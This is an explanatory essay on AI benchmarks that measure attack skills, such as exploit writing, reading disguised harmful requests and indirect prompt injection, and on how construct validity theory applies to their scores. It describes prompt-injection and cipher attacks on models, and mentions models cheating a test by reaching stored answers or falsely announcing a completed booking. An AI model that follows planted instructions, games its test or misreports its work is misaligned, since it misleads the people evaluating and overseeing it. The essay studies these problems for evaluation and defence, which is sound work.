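# AI benchmarks whose measured skill is also an attack: design, release and interpretation

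## How a test of skill can also be a set of attack tools

AI developers, governments and independent researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks test skills that raise little concern, such as solving equations or repairing a faulty program. A smaller group tests skills that are themselves attacks, or that an attack depends on. These include breaking into software, reading text disguised to get past a filter, and knowing how to handle a dangerous pathogen. Such tests are useful because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model could help someone break into computer systems, and it can only find out by measuring something close to that skill.

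*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model can build a working attack. The model gets the source code of a real program with a known security flaw, a short description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program, so the model has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code with privileges an outsider should never be able to get. To check the result, the researchers hide a freshly generated secret where only such an attack could reach it, and the model must submit the secret. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the model used that flaw or got in another way.

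Without its scoring, a benchmark of this kind is a collection of flawed programs, each with instructions for triggering its flaw. Every successful run also produces a working attack.

### The terms

A language model on its own only produces text. During a test, a *harness* gives it tools, instructions and a working environment, such as a command line inside an isolated virtual machine. The term comes from software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a program under controlled, observable conditions (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats every benchmark score as a result of both the model and its harness, because the same model may behave differently with other tools or more retries.

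The *scorer* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates why the choice matters with an AI travel agent. The agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scorer that reads only the announcement will pass it. In the exploit test above, one scorer is the program that checks the secret and another is the AI system that reads the record.

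*Capability* means what a model can do when it is trying and nothing blocks it. A model that could write an attack but declines to do so still has the capability. A *safeguard*, such as refusal training or a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, holds it back. Anyone measuring capability therefore has to remove the safeguards. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under trusted-access programmes, in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off some safeguards for approved security researchers. Those programmes remove only the filters that operate while a model is in use. Refusal habits learned in training remain and can still block the model, so even these tests only approximate a measurement of capability.

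*Model vulnerability* is how readily a model under attack produces what its developer meant it to refuse or avoid. For example, a chatbot is vulnerable if it refuses a plain request for harmful instructions but answers the same request when it is disguised. A very capable model may be harder to trick than a weak one.

Security specialists also use "vulnerability" for defects in computer systems. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists well over a dozen definitions under *vulnerability*. Most describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit, but one is, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity." The narrower term *software flaw* is less ambiguous. It means a defect in a program that might let someone breach its security, such as a missing check on the length of an input.

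An *exploit* is a working use of a software flaw that achieves something the system should forbid. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of work, and *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stages with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. An analysis explains in words what is wrong with the code. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real and reachable but gives an intruder nothing more. The exploit gives its user remote control of the server. Public collections of attack code often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a file's label doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

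A *software defence* protects the program or machine under attack by making a flaw harder to exploit. For example, many operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot know beforehand where anything is. Software defences are easy to confuse with safeguards because both can make an attack fail, but a safeguard restrains the model that might carry out the attack. Different companies are usually responsible for the two.

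*Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (World Health Organization, 2026) describes *dual-use* research as having the potential for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Taken literally, that covers nearly all research, since almost any result can eventually help somebody do harm. For benchmarks, it is more useful to limit the term to legitimate research whose results someone could also use directly to cause harm. (Official American definitions are changing. In July, the United States Government (2026) replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research with a policy on high-risk life sciences research, and the new list of definitions has no entry for the term.) Exploit writing fits this narrower definition well. A working exploit lets a defender judge how serious a flaw is and which patch to install first, and it spares an attacker the work of writing one.

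### Who attacks, and what the score counts

In benchmarks like *ExploitGym*, the model is the attacker, and its score rises with the number of exploits it produces. Wang and colleagues warn that higher scores reflect stronger abilities or risks but "not necessarily better or safer models", as readers of a league table usually assume.

With other benchmarks, the model is the target of an attack that tries to make it misbehave, and the attack works only if the model has the skill being measured. Reading disguised text is the clearest case. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues use a test called CipherBench to measure how accurately models decode harmless text. A model has to understand a disguised request before it can comply with it, so the test also measures a skill that an attacker needs the model to have. A separate measure, the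 *attack success rate*, describes how vulnerable the model is under a stated procedure, as the share of attack goals that a scorer counts as met.

Some benchmarks involve no attack, but their questions and answers are themselves hazardous. A test of whether a model knows how to work with a dangerous pathogen needs an answer key, which a person could also study. Benchmark designers often try to avoid this by substituting *proxy tasks*, which are less hazardous questions, on the assumption that the two kinds of knowledge are correlated. Saebo and colleagues describe WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as mainly a multiple-choice proxy in cybersecurity, which does not test whether a model can carry out an operation.

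One benchmark can combine these arrangements. For each flaw in *CyberDualEval*, Saebo and colleagues ask the model for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. They record whether the model complies with each request and, for a subset of requests, separately check whether its output works. This lets them treat a refusal as evidence about safeguards and a failed exploit as evidence about skill. Many benchmarks don't record the two separately.

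### What a benchmark release contains

"Releasing a benchmark" can mean publishing anything from a table of scores to a complete laboratory. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses a small invented example, BrokenBench, that has most of the parts. A model works inside isolated containers, each holding a program with one known flaw. The benchmark also has configuration files and scoring software. The answers, which include a working exploit for every program, are stored outside the containers, where the model is not supposed to reach them. With the records of past runs and the final scores, there are six kinds of material, each useful to different people in different ways.

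| Part of the release | To a researcher | To a defender | To an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | They show what the test really asks of a model. | They point to flaws and requests that need attention. | They are a list of weaknesses worth trying. |
| Vulnerable environments (flawed software, packaged and ready to run) | Other teams can repeat the test under the same conditions. | Security staff can try out patches and software defences without risk to live systems. | They make a practice range that would otherwise take skill and time to build. |
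| Reference solutions (known correct answers) | They prove that a task is solvable and that the scorer works. | They allow a direct check that a patch stops the attack. | They are finished exploits or hazardous answers. |
| Harness | It lets different teams test different models in the same way. | A security team can use it to examine its own software. | With some changes, it can direct a model at other people's software. |
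| Run logs | They reveal how a model reached its result, including by cheating. | They show what an automated attack looks like while it is under way. | They may contain a whole attack, or a useful part of one. |
| Scores | They allow comparison between models and over time. | They indicate how quickly the threat is growing. | They help in choosing a model. |

The reference solution is the hardest item in the table to decide about. Anthropic recommends one for every task, because a task that no model solves may be broken, and a known answer that passes the scorer rules that out. This advice is harmless for an ordinary programming benchmark, but following it for an exploit benchmark means stockpiling working attacks. *ExploitGym* does not have a reference exploit for every task, mainly because exploits are difficult to write. Wang and colleagues see one advantage in this, since complete solutions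 are less likely to be in models' training data. The drawback is that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, and failing on those does not show that a model lacks skill.

Run logs can hold everything that a model wrote, every command it issued and every reply it received, so the log of a successful exploit run contains the exploit. Publishing only the logs of failed runs would not remove the danger, because a skilled attacker could complete a model's unfinished exploit, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise. Researchers still have a strong case for wanting the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents across many benchmarks, automated log analysis exposed a data leak that invalidated one agent's results. The final scores alone could not have explained what had gone wrong.

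### Misread scores and misused materials

A model that solves very few tasks on an exploit benchmark may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, handled its tools badly or run out of time, or the software's defences may have held. The AI company could take the low score as a sign that the model is safe, and the software company could take it as a sign that its product is well defended, and both could be wrong. A high score is also ambiguous. The model may have found an easier flaw than the intended one, or remembered a published solution. It may even have attacked the test itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a model that is good at getting around security may find it easier to break into the place where the answers are stored than to solve the task.

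Such a score depends on what the model can do, what someone can make it do, and how well defended the system under attack is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define in advance what they mean to measure and to measure its components separately. The guidance also treats capability tests and attempts to defeat safeguards as different kinds of evaluation. A score has *construct validity* if evidence and theory support reading it as a measure of the intended property. With attack skills, a mistake about construct validity can affect decisions on whether to release a model.

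The other problem is with the materials, and it would remain even if everyone read the scores correctly. One straightforward precaution is to include only flaws that the software's maintainers have already patched, as Wang and colleagues did. This protects everyone who has installed the patch, but does less for people running old versions. Other precautions are still fairly loose. The checklist printed with *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use security tools, includes a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The answer given is yes, with a reference to an ethical statement. The checklist lists usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters as possible safeguards. It also acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide, and its standard is a "best faith effort".

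The less work a file leaves to the person who downloads it, the more harm it could do. Saebo and colleagues use this idea to rate proofs of concept on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the file shows only that someone can reach the flawed code. At the highest, it achieves the unauthorised aim directly or after trivial changes. The scale rates what a correct response would give an attacker, not the severity of the underlying flaw, so a very serious flaw can have a nearly harmless demonstration.

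The obvious remedy is to withhold the dangerous parts, which can also make the measurement more reliable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that private questions or answers reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. But outside researchers cannot check whether the scorer was right without seeing the answers, environments or logs.

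## What it takes for a score to measure what it claims

If a benchmark's designers published every answer and log, outside researchers could check whether the scorer had counted correctly, but they would still have to work out what the count measured. Nobody can directly observe exploitation skill or resistance to misuse in a model. AI researchers have started to borrow the theory of construct validity, which psychologists developed to deal with the same difficulty in measuring anxiety and intelligence in people.

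### Defining a property by its relations

Some tests need hardly any theory. An employer who chooses workers with a wooden-block test only has to check that high scorers later do the job well. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, in which no outside standard is good enough to check the score against. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of expected relations linking it to other constructs and, at some points, to observable things.

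"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the hypothetical example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X could measure either anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

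An exploit benchmark needs testable predictions about its scores. If the score measures exploitation skill, models with high scores should do well on other exploit tests, and the same model should score lower once software defences make the flaws harder to exploit. Scores should depend much less on, say, how well a model follows formatting instructions. If the designer commits to predictions like these, other people can check whether the score measures exploitation skill.

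When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor check. Suppose the models that lead one exploit benchmark do badly on another. One of the benchmarks may be measuring something else, or exploitation may be two uncorrelated skills. Researchers may revise the theory to say so as long as they test the revision on new data. Cronbach and Meehl are stricter about practical decisions, where they put the burden of proof on the test.

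They also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students taking a mathematics test keep misreading the questions, a low score no longer shows that they are bad at mathematics. An AI agent's run log can provide the same kind of evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they thought researchers could often set bounds. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory measure of creative problem-solving, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. The true share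 then seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent, a range that further studies could narrow.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, an exploit score can be good evidence that a model can write exploits but poor evidence that a company's software is badly defended.

### What a test leaves out and what it lets in

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick names two main threats to construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test misses important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history exam because its language is difficult, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

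An exploit benchmark with only one kind of software flaw would underrepresent exploitation skill. Other factors would affect scores for reasons unrelated to that skill: awkward tools would make a task harder, and having memorised a published exploit would make it easier. Messick thinks both threats, underrepresentation and irrelevant factors, are present in every assessment, so the useful question is how large they are.

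What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, a model's inability to read disguised requests belongs in a measure of how often those requests succeed against the model as it stands, but it contaminates a measure of whether safety training works, because a model that cannot read a request has had no chance to refuse it.

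### A worked example with two traits and two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offers a practical way to look for such contamination. It treats every test as a combination of a trait, the property of interest, and a method of measuring it. Two tests can agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. To separate the two explanations, researchers need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant* evidence is weak agreement between measures of supposedly different traits.

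A hypothetical study measures two traits in 40 models, reading disguised text and refusing harmful requests. The researchers measure each trait with short single prompts, which a program scores, and with long conversations, which people score. The reading tests contain only harmless text. The refusal tests contain disguised harmful requests, and the score is the share of requests the model does not fulfil (one minus the attack success rate). Each method has its own set of disguises, which it uses in both tests.

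All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a test's results match when it is repeated.

**Invented case A: refusing is largely separate from reading**

| | Reading, short | Reading, long | Refusing, short | Refusing, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, short | (0.90) | | | |
| Reading, long | 0.75 | (0.86) | | |
| Refusing, short | −0.30 | −0.20 | (0.88) | |
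| Refusing, long | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.70 | (0.84) |

Campbell and Fiske check four things. First, two methods of measuring the same trait should correlate substantially, and here the correlations are 0.75 for reading and 0.70 for refusing. Second, these correlations should be stronger than those between tests that share neither trait nor method, which are −0.15 and −0.20. (The minus sign shows the direction of a relation, not its strength.) Third, they should be stronger than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are −0.30 and −0.25. Fourth, the traits should be related in the same pattern throughout the table. This check is weak with only two traits, but reading and refusing are at least negatively correlated everywhere.

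A separate "resistance" score would be justified if models that refuse more in short prompts also refuse more in long conversations, and if differences in their reading skill explain little of that correlation.

**Invented case B: the refusal tests mostly measure reading**

| | Reading, short | Reading, long | Refusing, short | Refusing, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, short | (0.90) | | | |
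| Reading, long | 0.75 | (0.86) | | |
| Refusing, short | −0.80 | −0.68 | (0.88) | |
| Refusing, long | −0.67 | −0.75 | 0.61 | (0.84) |

The two refusal tests still correlate 0.61 in case B, but each correlates at least as strongly with both reading tests, including the one that uses a different method. A designer who reported only the 0.61 could present it as good evidence. The likely explanation is that weak readers do not understand the requests and the scorer counts their confusion as refusal. If resistance is by definition independent of reading, Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic implies that at least 64 per cent (0.80 squared) of the variation in the short refusal scores is irrelevant to resistance.

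The difference between the cases is clearer from the *partial correlation*, which estimates how far two tests would still agree among models with the same score on a third. If *a* is the correlation between the two refusal tests, and *b* and *c* are their correlations with the short reading test, the partial correlation is (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)). This gives 0.69 in case A and only 0.17 in case B, where the agreement between the refusal tests almost disappears once reading is held constant.

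Psychologists have abandoned a construct because of this kind of evidence. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" alongside a test of general mental alertness. In Campbell and Fiske's rearrangement of the data, three parts of the social intelligence test correlate only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, less than they correlate with parts of the other test. The scores gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

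A score can also reflect the method of measurement more than the trait. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend using methods that are as independent as possible. Two refusal tests with the same prompts and the same scorer could agree just because they share a method.

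Judging such a table by eye has limits, because raw correlations mix real relations with measurement error and the original guidelines include no formal tests of whether one correlation is larger than another. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate the correlations between the underlying traits, corrected for error, and then test the differences statistically, demonstrating the method on data from 18,047 people. With only 40 models, the gap in case B between 0.61 and 0.67 could easily be chance. The conclusion therefore rests on the reading correlations being at least as strong, which is enough to undermine the claim of a separate trait.

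### From a performance to a decision

An AI company usually wants a score to support a conclusion or decision. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that anyone who relies on a score should set out the inferences that lead from what the test-taker did to that conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind them. Kane judges validity by whether this argument is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible.

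Suppose a model is scored as solving 30 of 100 exploit tasks, and its developer therefore decides to offer it only to vetted users. Trusting the score assumes that the scorer accepted only real exploits. Treating the score as a measure of exploitation skill assumes that the tasks represent the range of exploitation work, and that the model neither remembered the answers nor refused to try. Restricting the model because of that skill also assumes that this much skill would help real attackers, and that the restriction would do more good than harm. Even strong evidence that the scorer is accurate does not show that the skill would help attackers.

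The way a score is added up also needs to be justified. Messick discusses Kane's earlier example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. An ordinary total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, although a student may need all of them for calculus. An average over exploit tasks does the same, so two models can both score 30 when one solves only easy tasks and the other solves a few of the hardest.

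Specialists disagree about whether the effects of using a test belong to its validity. Messick includes them, but he counts a harmful effect against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, a condition that many summaries of his view omit. If a developer withholds a model because of an inflated exploit score, and defenders lose a useful tool, that is a measurement problem, whereas the same loss after an accurate score is a policy problem. Messick presented his scheme as a grid crossing evidence and consequences with interpretation and use. Shepard (2016) calls the grid a mistake because it encouraged people to separate aspects of validity that belong together, and wants researchers to evaluate validity for particular uses.

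Kane separates interpretation from use more sharply. Evidence that a score measures a skill does not validate a decision based on that score, and rejecting the decision does not necessarily discredit the measurement. This separation suits attack benchmarks because model developers, software companies and governments may use the same score for different purposes.

### Whether the property must cause the score

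The psychometrician Denny Borsboom thinks Kane's approach is too broad because it can support any interpretation with any kind of evidence. He argues that validity concerns a specific claim, such as that a test measures verbal intelligence, and that this claim is true if differences in verbal intelligence cause differences in the scores. Correlations are only indirect evidence of this, since two scores may rise together because a third factor affects both.

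This is a serious objection, but the broader theory already covers causes. Messick wants researchers to identify the mechanisms behind test performance and check that test-takers use them, and he recommends experiments that should change the scores if the interpretation is right. Kane's approach also requires a developer who claims that safety training produces a high refusal score to provide evidence for that causal claim. Moreover, a causal account would not settle whether the developer should release the model.

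Defining validity purely in terms of causation raises a further difficulty. Cronbach and Meehl allow some constructs to be little more than summaries of related behaviour. "Exploitation skill" may be one of these, a name for a collection of abilities with no single property behind it. A score could still help predict what a model will do on similar tasks.

Even so, Borsboom's criterion is attractive for AI because researchers can run experiments on models that would be impossible with people. A developer can give the same test to versions of a model with and without refusal training. If the refusal score hardly changes, the training is not producing the score, regardless of what the score correlates with. In case B above, one would expect roughly this result for the weakest readers.

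### What AI benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how far AI benchmark designers deal with these questions. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was intended to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

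Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the articles they reviewed defined the property being measured. They considered 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. They give "harmlessness" as a typical contested term. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.

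These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from specialist venues, so it may not represent work on cybersecurity or biology well. It mostly counts what the articles reported, and an article can present evidence of validity and still be wrong.

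The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark designers. The right-hand column below applies them to a test of whether a model resists disguised harmful requests.

| Recommendation | What it could mean for a resistance test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State whether failing to understand a request counts as resistance. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Test separately whether the model can read harmless text in the same disguises. |
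| Construct a representative dataset | Choose topics and disguises by a stated rule, not by what is easiest to find. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the requests come from an older benchmark, explain its faults and compare the results. |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some requests private and check whether models have trained on the others. |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report how uncertain each score is before ranking the models. |
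| Analyse the errors | Read the unfulfilled requests and count how many the model refused and how many it misunderstood. |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the score should predict behaviour in ordinary use, and compare it with existing tests. |

Measuring only the phenomenon is probably the most important of these for attack benchmarks. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show how even a good benchmark can fail to do this. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. But its designers say its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension and partly from logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would like to know how much each contributes. They are also cautious about treating success on it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

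### An attempt to measure validity statistically

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Kearns, who co-wrote the benchmark review, tried to quantify construct validity for AI in a 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

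Kearns starts from the latent factor model, a standard tool of psychology that explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities. It is written *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a list of one AI model's scores, *f* is its hidden abilities, *L* is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to each test. There is convergent evidence when several tests depend strongly on the same ability, and discriminant evidence when other tests depend on it much less.

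Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so what looks like an ability in a statistical analysis may only be size. This problem has no close human equivalent. Kearns suspects that it affected Ilić and Gignac, who had reported an "artificial general ability" that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in benchmark results. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* therefore lets each ability depend on the logarithm of a language model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), plus a remainder that size does not explain. It also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, starting from the level of random guessing.

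Kearns used a public leaderboard's scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant ability explained 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared and was moderately related to model size. In the structured model, the three largest abilities explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Based on the tasks involved, Kearns interprets them as something like simple counting and parsing, reasoning that involves some understanding of meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

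Kearns's results give less clear support than the thesis suggests for its conclusion that the single general ability was an illusion created by size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size split the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant ability. All three abilities in the structured model also remained related to size.

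The structured model did better on some of the statistical comparisons. Adding size improved two standard measures that reward good fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worsened measures of fit alone. Kearns then removed each group of questions in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict how the best-performing fifth of models scored on the removed group. The average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of the difference came from one group of questions, on the order of events in time.

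Kearns makes no causal claim, so Borsboom's objection would apply here too. The data contain no safety tests, and they could not have shown a refusal anyway, because the leaderboard's scorer takes whichever answer option the model assigns the highest probability. Every question was multiple choice and went through the same scorer, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard the study measures many traits with a single method. It therefore cannot distinguish an ability from skill at that kind of test.

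## When an attack works only on a model able to understand it

In the invented case B, the refusal tests mostly measured reading ability, and real attacks can cause the same confusion. Using CipherBench, Handa and colleagues found that disguised harmful requests succeeded more often on models that were better at reading encoded harmless text. Poor reading can therefore protect a model, but this protection does not come from safety training and may disappear when the developer releases a model that reads better.

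### Two rates behind one number

If an attack can succeed only when the model understands the request, the attack success rate is the product of two other rates:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies | understands)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second rate covers only the requests that the model understood. The formula assumes that an attack can't succeed if the model doesn't understand the request, and it ignores mistakes by the scorer. Two invented models show how much information can be lost by looking only at the product.

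| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 20% | 95% |
| Compliance with the requests understood | 90% | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 18% | 28.5% |
| Attack success rate if the model understood 95% | 85.5% | 28.5% |

A complies with nearly every attack it can read, and its raw attack success rate is lower than B's because it can read fewer of them. If A read as well as B and kept complying at the same rate, attacks on it would succeed 85.5 per cent of the time.

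The raw rate measures present exposure, or how often these requests, in this disguise, would succeed against the model as it is now. A company that only wants to know this would be right to prefer A, though that preference may no longer hold if someone sends A a harmful request in a form it can read. The conditional rate, in the second row, measures the strength of refusal, which a developer needs to know to judge whether safety training has worked.

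The 85.5 per cent is a projection and could be wrong, because A's 90 per cent comes only from the fifth of the requests that it managed to read. Those were probably the simplest, and A might treat the others differently. The conditional rate is also less certain than the raw one because it rests on fewer cases. If the test had 100 requests, A understood only 20 of them, and chance alone would leave its compliance rate uncertain between roughly 70 and 97 per cent.

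Evaluating an AI agent requires a third rate. An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages or files that an agent reads, which is called *indirect prompt injection*. The attack succeeds only if the agent understands the instructions, starts following them and finishes the job. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the last two steps separately for web-browsing agents. OpenAI's o1 began the attacker's task in 85.7 per cent of cases and completed it in 16.7 per cent, so it finished about a fifth of what it began. Four other models began between 22.6 and 51.2 per cent of the tasks and finished only 5 to 7 per cent of those. In a later summary of *WASP*, the researchers called this "security by incompetence".

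A test that counted only completed attacks would have made all five models look fairly safe, although most of them were easy to divert. These were early agents, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the gap between starting an attack and completing it has probably narrowed. Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents might be more exposed unless developers added proper protections.

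### Estimating understanding with harmless requests

Researchers can estimate how often a model understands disguised requests by using a *matched harmless control*, a set of harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones. The share that the model answers correctly is an estimate of P(understands). Dividing the attack success rate by that share estimates how often the model complies with harmful requests it understands. For model A, an attack success rate of 18 per cent divided by a P(understands) of 20 per cent gives 90 per cent.

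This works only if the model treats the harmless requests as harmless. A cautious model may decline any disguised request or reply vaguely, and a scorer that only looks for correct answers will count this as a failure to understand. Suppose B understands 95 per cent of the harmless requests but declines a third of those. It answers about 63 per cent, and because of this caution the division puts its compliance at 45 per cent when the true figure is 30.

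The two sets of requests can also differ in difficulty. Harmful requests may be longer or more technical than the controls, so that A understands 40 per cent of the controls but only 20 per cent of the requests that matter. Its estimated compliance would then be 45 per cent, half the true figure. With both errors in the same study, A and B would seem to refuse equally well. (If the controls were the harder set, the estimate could exceed 100 per cent, which would at least make the mismatch obvious.)

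Designers can reduce the difference in difficulty by matching the two sets for length, vocabulary and subject. Refusals are harder to deal with because, although a scorer can record explicit refusals separately from wrong answers, a model may also give a deliberately poor answer without disclosing it.

Agent tests often use a cruder control: running the same task without the attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 of its 19 models. Each model worked on 40 tasks, such as debugging and managing files, with and without planted instructions, and a language model judged the results. On average, 19.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The smallest Llama model, with about 3 billion parameters, completed only 17.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9 per cent of the time, the third-highest rate in the study. Being bad at the user's task did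 not stop it from following the attacker's instructions, which may well have been easier. This control measures general competence, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether a model understands the attack.

Runs without an attack can still show that a score is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2 per cent, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is odd because Sonnet is the larger model. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a spending limit had cut Sonnet's runs short, and that its low attack success rate "should not be read as robustness".

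They also counted explicit refusals, which made up at most 1 per cent of any model's attacked runs, so the great majority of failed attacks ended in some other way. A model may have understood the planted instructions and ignored them without saying so, which is real resistance, or it may never have reached or understood them. The success rate does not distinguish between these outcomes.

Another approach is to keep the models the same and change how readable the attack is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) compared different ways of presenting web pages to 13 models, over 5,200 runs. Planted instructions worked in 3.9 per cent of runs when the models received the page as plain text, 1.1 per cent when they received its HTML code, and 0.2 per cent when they received the raw server response. With the harder formats, models often failed before producing any usable output, so the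 paper warns against reading the lower rates as resistance.

The comparison is informative because the models did not change, but it does not fully isolate understanding. Page code also contains cues about which text belongs to the page, and the stronger models seemed to use them, so the format may have affected whether a model complied as well as whether it understood.

### Capability and attack success

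More capable models generally understand more disguised requests, which raises the attack success rate. Better training may offset this by making them comply with fewer of the requests they understand. Suppose three successive models understand 30, 60 and 95 per cent of disguised requests and comply with 60, 40 and 20 per cent of those. The attack then succeeds 18, 24 and 19 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only these success rates would conclude that capability hardly matters, although both understanding and compliance changed a great deal.

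Some of the earliest evidence suggested that a model's ability to understand planted instructions makes it more vulnerable to them. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes tests from 2022 in which such instructions took control of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) 24.28 per cent of the time and GPT-2 (1.5 billion) only 7.85 per cent of the time. One explanation in the study is that a limited model may be unable to do anything except its assigned task, such as translation, and so cannot follow a new instruction. The study also claims that later research has confirmed the link between size and vulnerability. This claim is too strong because later results have been mixed, and even in the 2022 tests a small model, Babbage, appeared more vulnerable than a larger related model, Curie.

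In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison to find out which safety benchmarks mainly track general capability. A company could use such benchmarks to present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. The researchers combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted combination that captured the most variation (70.8 per cent). They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

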